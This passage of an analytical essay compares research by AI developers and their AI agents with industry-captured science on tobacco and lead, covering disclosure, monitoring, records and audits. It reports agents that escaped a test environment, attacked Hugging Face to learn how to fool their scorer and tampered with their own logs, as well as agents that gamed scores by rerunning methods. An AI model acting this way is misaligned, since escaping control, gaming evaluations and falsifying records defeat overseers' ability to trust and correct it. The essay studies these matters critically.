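A company can also fund the tests that the public uses to judge its products. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

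Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch would hold back some problems to check the results. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding.

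When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, since the two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test. But readers of the December announcement needed to know that the company had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. A sponsor that waits for a favourable result before disclosing its role risks less from a bad one.

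### Meta's internal studies

The best evidence of a technology company withholding research concerns Meta's social media platforms rather than its AI models. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of how the company affected its users, including evidence that Instagram harmed some teenagers' mental health. In 2025 four more current or former employees gave Congress documents about children's safety in Meta's apps and virtual reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that these employees alleged the company had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy.

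The lawyers' advice resembles the position of the Brown & Williamson lawyer who wanted a sister company to "cease producing information". However, strict laws govern the collection of children's data, so a careful lawyer might give the same advice for an innocent reason.

A closer parallel is Meta's handling of a 2020 study, run with the survey firm Nielsen, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. In court filings that became public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta say that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results. Meta said the study was flawed because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. This is a reasonable objection, but Meta could have published the results along with it.

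In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Meta disputed both verdicts. As in the tobacco cases, the verdicts concern the companies' legal responsibility, and a scientist could accept them and still be unsure how much social media harms the average teenager.

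A subtler problem with Meta's published research is that different studies used different standards for statistical significance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that one Meta study of users' well-being counted a benefit as significant if the probability of such a result by chance was below 10%. In studies of the 2020 American election, Meta's researchers and their academic partners used a stricter standard. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, and the probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the researchers did not count the result as significant. The correction was good practice, but under the well-being study's standard, the same result would have counted as evidence that the platform affected votes.

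### The outside report on the Hugging Face attack

AI developers have also published findings that make their products look bad. Saunders gives two examples from Anthropic. One study described people who had let Claude make personal decisions for them and regretted it. In another, junior engineers who used the company's coding tool finished tasks not much faster than those who didn't, and understood the work less well. Tobacco companies did not publish research like this about cigarettes. But Anthropic is selective too, since a survey of its employees became public only through a leak.

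OpenAI went further after a serious accident in July 2026. It was testing AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. They published a joint 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

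Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI arranged for the outside groups METR and Redwood to talk with its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. From this material, the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that some 700 of them had joined the attack.

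They also corrected the usual account of why it happened. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to the test, as journalists had written. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI's own data supported this account, which was arguably more alarming than the one in the press.

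OpenAI's report was also unflattering. The company admitted that it took a week to discover that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and that it missed early signs. Philip Morris, by contrast, did not give independent scientists Victor DeNoble's notebooks and invite them to publish what they found.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activities that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, so readers cannot judge whether the wording contributed to the agents' actions. Its report included no code and none of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

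Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the attack itself secret, though it admitted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence. Hugging Face also had its own records and published a more technical account in July. Most experiments inside a company have no outside victim who can check the developer's story in this way.

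OpenAI later fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on the investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

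OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. In an open letter on 8 October 2026, the researchers disputed this, saying they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they worry colleagues are now afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI not to use the firings as an excuse to abandon its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

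Companies have real secrets, so OpenAI may have evidence against the three that it cannot publish. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three could make their case in public within about a week, whereas DeNoble had to wait ten years. The dismissals could still weaken the next investigation, because METR and Redwood needed employees willing to answer their questions.

### Companies that benefit from warnings

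An AI developer can sometimes benefit from saying that its technology is dangerous, whereas no tobacco company could have sold more cigarettes by saying that they were deadly. A warning that a model could help someone break into a bank's computers also tells customers that the model is very capable. Warnings may also attract employees and customers who care about safety, or lead to regulations that large developers can afford more easily than small ones.

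David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could replace many office workers, and Sacks called the warnings a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", eWeek reports. The White House itself opposed much regulation of AI, and Sacks offered no internal document like the tobacco companies' memos. Saunders, who is more sympathetic to Anthropic, also thinks its reputation rests partly on publishing bad results.

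A motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, just as sugar industry funding did not make Hegsted wrong about saturated fat. But selective reporting misleads readers just as effectively when the results are alarming. If a developer gives a model 50 chances to deceive its users and describes only the two in which it did, readers will overestimate the danger even if each description is accurate. They need to know how many tests the developer ran and what happened in the others.

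A September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute shows a better way to present such a risk. Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* reports that the economists who wrote it set out three scenarios, in which American unemployment in 2030 ranges from 3.9% to 11.9%. They assigned no probabilities and said that none was a forecast. A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to include the mildest scenario, in which unemployment is almost the same as it would be without AI.

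Developers' incentives therefore depend on the kind of harm. A warning about what future models might do can make a company look both powerful and responsible. The company gains much less by showing that its current product uses too much water, gives teenagers bad career advice or infringes copyright. Most of the research gaps that Strauss and colleagues found concern harms from products already in use, as do most of the subjects that OpenAI reportedly set aside.

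## Would AI researchers owned by one developer resemble captured science?

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic controls these agents, and part of its research is about whether its own models are safe. Unlike tobacco companies, which had to recruit scientists from universities, an AI developer can build its researchers.

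### What the agents do and what people still decide

Anthropic published this figure on 17 September, along with an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because they cannot see the records.

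METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks on a separate assessment of Anthropic. It concluded that people remain in control of the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, because individuals can work faster without the whole company speeding up as much. But each figure alone would give readers a very different idea of how far automation has gone.

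OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

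*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes something close to a small research collective, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner built from AI agents in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents' task was to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way of training the model, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to an AI monitor that looked for cheating. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, a separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it on a forum.

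The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one a method closes. If a model behaves well in 60% of test cases before training and 70% after, the method has closed (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 25%, of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closes 36% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.36 × 0.04), or 12%, while the ordinary average is 20%.

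The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. People had also chosen the faults, the tests and the rules against cheating, and those choices determined what the scores meant.

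### Choosing the questions

A developer decides what its agents work on, as any company does in its own laboratory. As a rough measure of its priorities, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Reuters reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative, because it classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. One week cannot show a trend, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety, but if it published the figures regularly, outsiders could notice a decline in safety's share.

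The agents also need a test whose score they can try to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no such test. A developer could therefore leave a harm unstudied just by not building a test for it. It is much easier to score whether a chatbot agrees with a false statement than whether people come to depend on the chatbot.

A developer can also influence how its agents approach a question. The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model had to look for scientists whose methods suited it, but a developer can train its agents, deliberately or by accident, to prefer such methods. The agents in the alignment experiment mostly followed the approach that dominated the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Agents surveying the literature on lead in 1960 would have found mostly Kehoe's work.

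These habits can change, and an owner can get more variety from its agents by requiring it. On two faults, the agents changed technique when another worked better. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that a model rated as novel, again on two faults. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to about 65, well above those of the human ideas.

### Controlling publication

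AI agents have no accepted way to send a paper to a journal against their owner's wishes. They also produce many results for the owner to choose from. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would probably still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A developer that published only that result would mislead people without faking anything.

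Some of the agents tried something similar. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Chen and colleagues reported the cheating, and they checked their chosen methods on simulated conversations they had not used to choose them. They also published figures that point to a side effect, which readers could not have found otherwise. Their rules rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. But scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases. Chance could explain each drop on its own, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The side effect is therefore probably real, although the ten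 cases used the same questions and so were not fully independent.

Anthropic has published worse news about itself. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe.

But even when the developer invites outsiders in, it still chooses what to disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).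 This is a better reason for secrecy than the tobacco companies had, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

METR still had much more freedom than the Bureau of Mines, whose reports on leaded gasoline were subject to Ethyl's approval. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagrees about an early warning threshold, which it says the models had plausibly crossed.

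Anthropic's public report said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The private version also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the two versions do not contradict each other. If Brinsa is right, the public version left out how close the estimate was to two. That is a much smaller gap than the one between the tobacco companies' memos and their advertisements.

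### Repeating the work

AI researchers could make their work easier to repeat than most university research. An agent's code, data and instructions are all files, so another agent can run the experiment again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had more or less mastered the test. Repeating work this way can be cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of training the models it studied, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

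Chen and colleagues mostly studied small models that anyone can download, so outsiders could repeat much of the work. They also had one Claude model train an unfinished version of another. The resulting model scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This part of the work bears most directly on Anthropic's products, but outsiders cannot repeat it because only Anthropic has the unfinished version.

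Rerunning the same code also reproduces any mistake in it, so outsiders need to try other methods too, as Patterson did with lead.

In mathematics, outsiders can sometimes check a result without repeating the research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run the checker, so readers do not have to trust OpenAI or its model. They still need to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one stated in the paper.

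Mathematicians need to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which OpenAI warns could contain errors. Checking hundreds of papers from one unreleased model could take specialists a long time. Until they have checked them, these papers are a company's claims about what its product can do.

Even a machine-checked proof doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how OpenAI chose the problems. That information matters a lot for judging how good the model is, though little for using the theorem. Formal proof is also little help with most questions about harm, because nobody knows how to write a claim like "this chatbot is safe for teenagers" as a theorem.

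### Rivals and shared errors

Several AI developers have their own money and agents, and many university researchers have public grants, so no company has a monopoly on AI research like the one Kehoe had on lead research. But each developer has something close to a monopoly on research into its own unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

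Agents inside one company can share blind spots, so 30,000 of them are not equivalent to 30,000 independent scientists. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude models surveyed the literature, did the research, approved the code, confirmed suspected cheating, and conducted and judged the conversations in the final safety test. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. All five will miss it once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten times if they are copies with the same blind spot. Real copies probably fall between these two rates, because the same model can give different answers on different attempts.

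This also affects how to interpret the 2.4% cheating rate, which counts only the cheating that Claude monitors caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

AI agents are not necessarily more careful when they work in teams. According to Anthropic's summary of another study, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

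Separate funding may not prevent shared errors. If a university uses Claude to check research that Claude did for Anthropic, Claude may miss its own mistakes, even though the university has its own money. A model from another developer would be a better check, although it may have learned from much of the same text and so share some of the same mistakes.

Human specialists can be a more independent check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

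The study covered only two cases, so it cannot show how often agents do bad research. The judges had worked on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. But they knew the subject well, and their judgments did not come from the same model as the agents' work. A developer that used only its own agents as reviewers would lose that kind of check.

### Dissent

Merrell Williams copied Brown & Williamson's papers, Victor DeNoble testified about his rat experiments and Frances Haugen leaked Meta's studies. An AI agent cannot resign and talk to a reporter, and as agents take over more of the work, fewer people will know what a developer has found. Suppose each person who knows about a suppressed result has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one will speak is 87% if 200 people know, but about 10% if only ten do.

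Developers also have good reasons to stop agents from leaking. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. After the attack on Hugging Face, few people would want agents that broke the rules whenever they thought it was justified. But the controls that stop an agent from attacking another company could also stop it from revealing a hidden study.

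An agent can object in its reports or its reasoning, but a person may never read the objection. Mint reports that a second Anthropic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Anthropic designed this system to find dangerous behaviour rather than scientific disagreement, so an objection to how the company presented a result might not be among the 50.

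Outside investigators could question the agents, which have no careers to protect. They could ask the same question in many forms and compare the answers. But the developer trained the agents and may have influenced their answers. The freedom of the remaining human staff therefore matters more as their numbers fall, which makes OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers more worrying.

### Records

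Agents can leave much fuller records than people. A tobacco lawyer could give advice over lunch, but agents mostly communicate in text, which a developer can save. Chen and colleagues also locked each agent's paper before the agent saw any results, so it could not rewrite its plan to fit them. Somebody with all 1,601 papers and their scores could count the failures as well as the successes. Medical journals required researchers to register trials in advance for similar reasons.

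But the developer holds the logs and decides how long to keep them. Philip Morris went on deleting old emails after a judge told it to preserve evidence. The agents can also tamper with records of their own actions, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. And a court that obtained logs of a billion decisions would need a good way to search them, just as the lawyers in Minnesota needed the tobacco companies' indexes.

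A developer could make its records easier to trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of each research plan before the experiment starts. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. The fingerprints would reveal nothing useful to competitors, but an auditor who later obtained the plans could use them to detect any that were missing or altered. The auditor would not catch an experiment that the developer never registered, but it would be harder for the developer to run 150 experiments and claim to have run only one.

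### Whether a developer needs true results

A developer has a strong reason to want its agents to do honest research. If it believes a false result about how to train models, its next model will be worse and its competitors will gain. Cigarette companies, by contrast, could sell their product without knowing whether smoking caused cancer.

Some safety research also protects the developer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Research that revealed the agents' behaviour earlier might have saved the company a lot of trouble.

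This makes it likely that developers will learn the truth about many things, but not that they will publish it. Tobacco companies got accurate information from their own chemists and research committee, and still misled the public. Selective sharing even depends on accurate information, because a sponsor has to see every result to know which ones to share.

How much this matters depends on the research question. The table compares what a developer gains from knowing the answer to each question with what it could gain if the public believed a different answer.

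| Question | Does the developer gain from knowing? | Could it gain if the public were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code run? | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Does a new training method work? | Yes | Sometimes, if the error misleads competitors |
| How much is AI speeding up its research? | Yes | Yes; a high figure may impress investors and a low one may calm regulators |
| Is a new model safe to release? | Yes | Yes, if the true answer would delay the release |
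| Does long use harm some customers? | Partly; knowing may also increase its legal liability | Yes |

In code and mathematics, research by a developer's own AI agents could be more open than much university science, provided the developer publishes its files. Outsiders could then rerun the work in an afternoon, and the developer would have little reason to deceive them.

When studying harms to customers, the same agents could more closely resemble the Council for Tobacco Research. They might do excellent work on questions that could not hurt sales, while the developer avoided the rest. Nobody would have to tell an agent to lie. OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish research on job losses suggests that human researchers in AI companies already face this kind of pressure.

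It is harder to say whether research on a model's safety for release would resemble captured science. A developer needs the right answer but may want to publish a more comfortable one. It may also persuade itself that the evidence is better than it is. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and said that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one in the report. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. An honest company could make both mistakes, and outside reviewers noticed them.

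### What evaluators and laws could change

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. It says they will have access to its systems, processes and data comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI has also promised to bring in outside safety auditors. McCandlish says METR's assessment began earlier and is separate from Anthropic's plan, so it is a preview of what such evaluators might do rather than the plan's first result.

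Embedded evaluators would mainly improve dissent and access to records, because people with other employers would see what the agents had done. They could also widen the research agenda if they chose their own questions. The developer might still control most of what is published. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic still kept most of its best evidence from the public. Evaluators' contracts should therefore specify what they may publish and who can dismiss them.

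On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The tobacco companies' Frank Statement was also a voluntary promise to cooperate. An auditor who saw the research logs could make it harder for a company to lose or hide them, but the company could stop cooperating if the auditor found something that would cost it money.

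A legal duty, such as an audit law in Illinois, is harder for a developer to abandon. Its effect on research would depend on what the auditors had to examine. If they only checked whether a company had followed its own safety plan, they might never learn about a study it had dropped. A law that also covered dropped studies would help expose suppression.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these powers in August 2026. They could give outsiders more access to records and new ways to test models, without anyone having to be injured or file a lawsuit first. That requirement was one of the main obstacles in the tobacco and lead cases. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the public may not see what it finds.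 The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could leave out many of the experiments that agents run inside a company.

All these measures give outsiders more access to research that a developer has already chosen to do. Studying the questions it chooses not to study would take separate funding, as it did with lead. Public funders could pay for long studies of how AI products affect their users, but the researchers would also need usage data from the developers. If the researchers relied on AI agents, it would be better to use models from more than one company.
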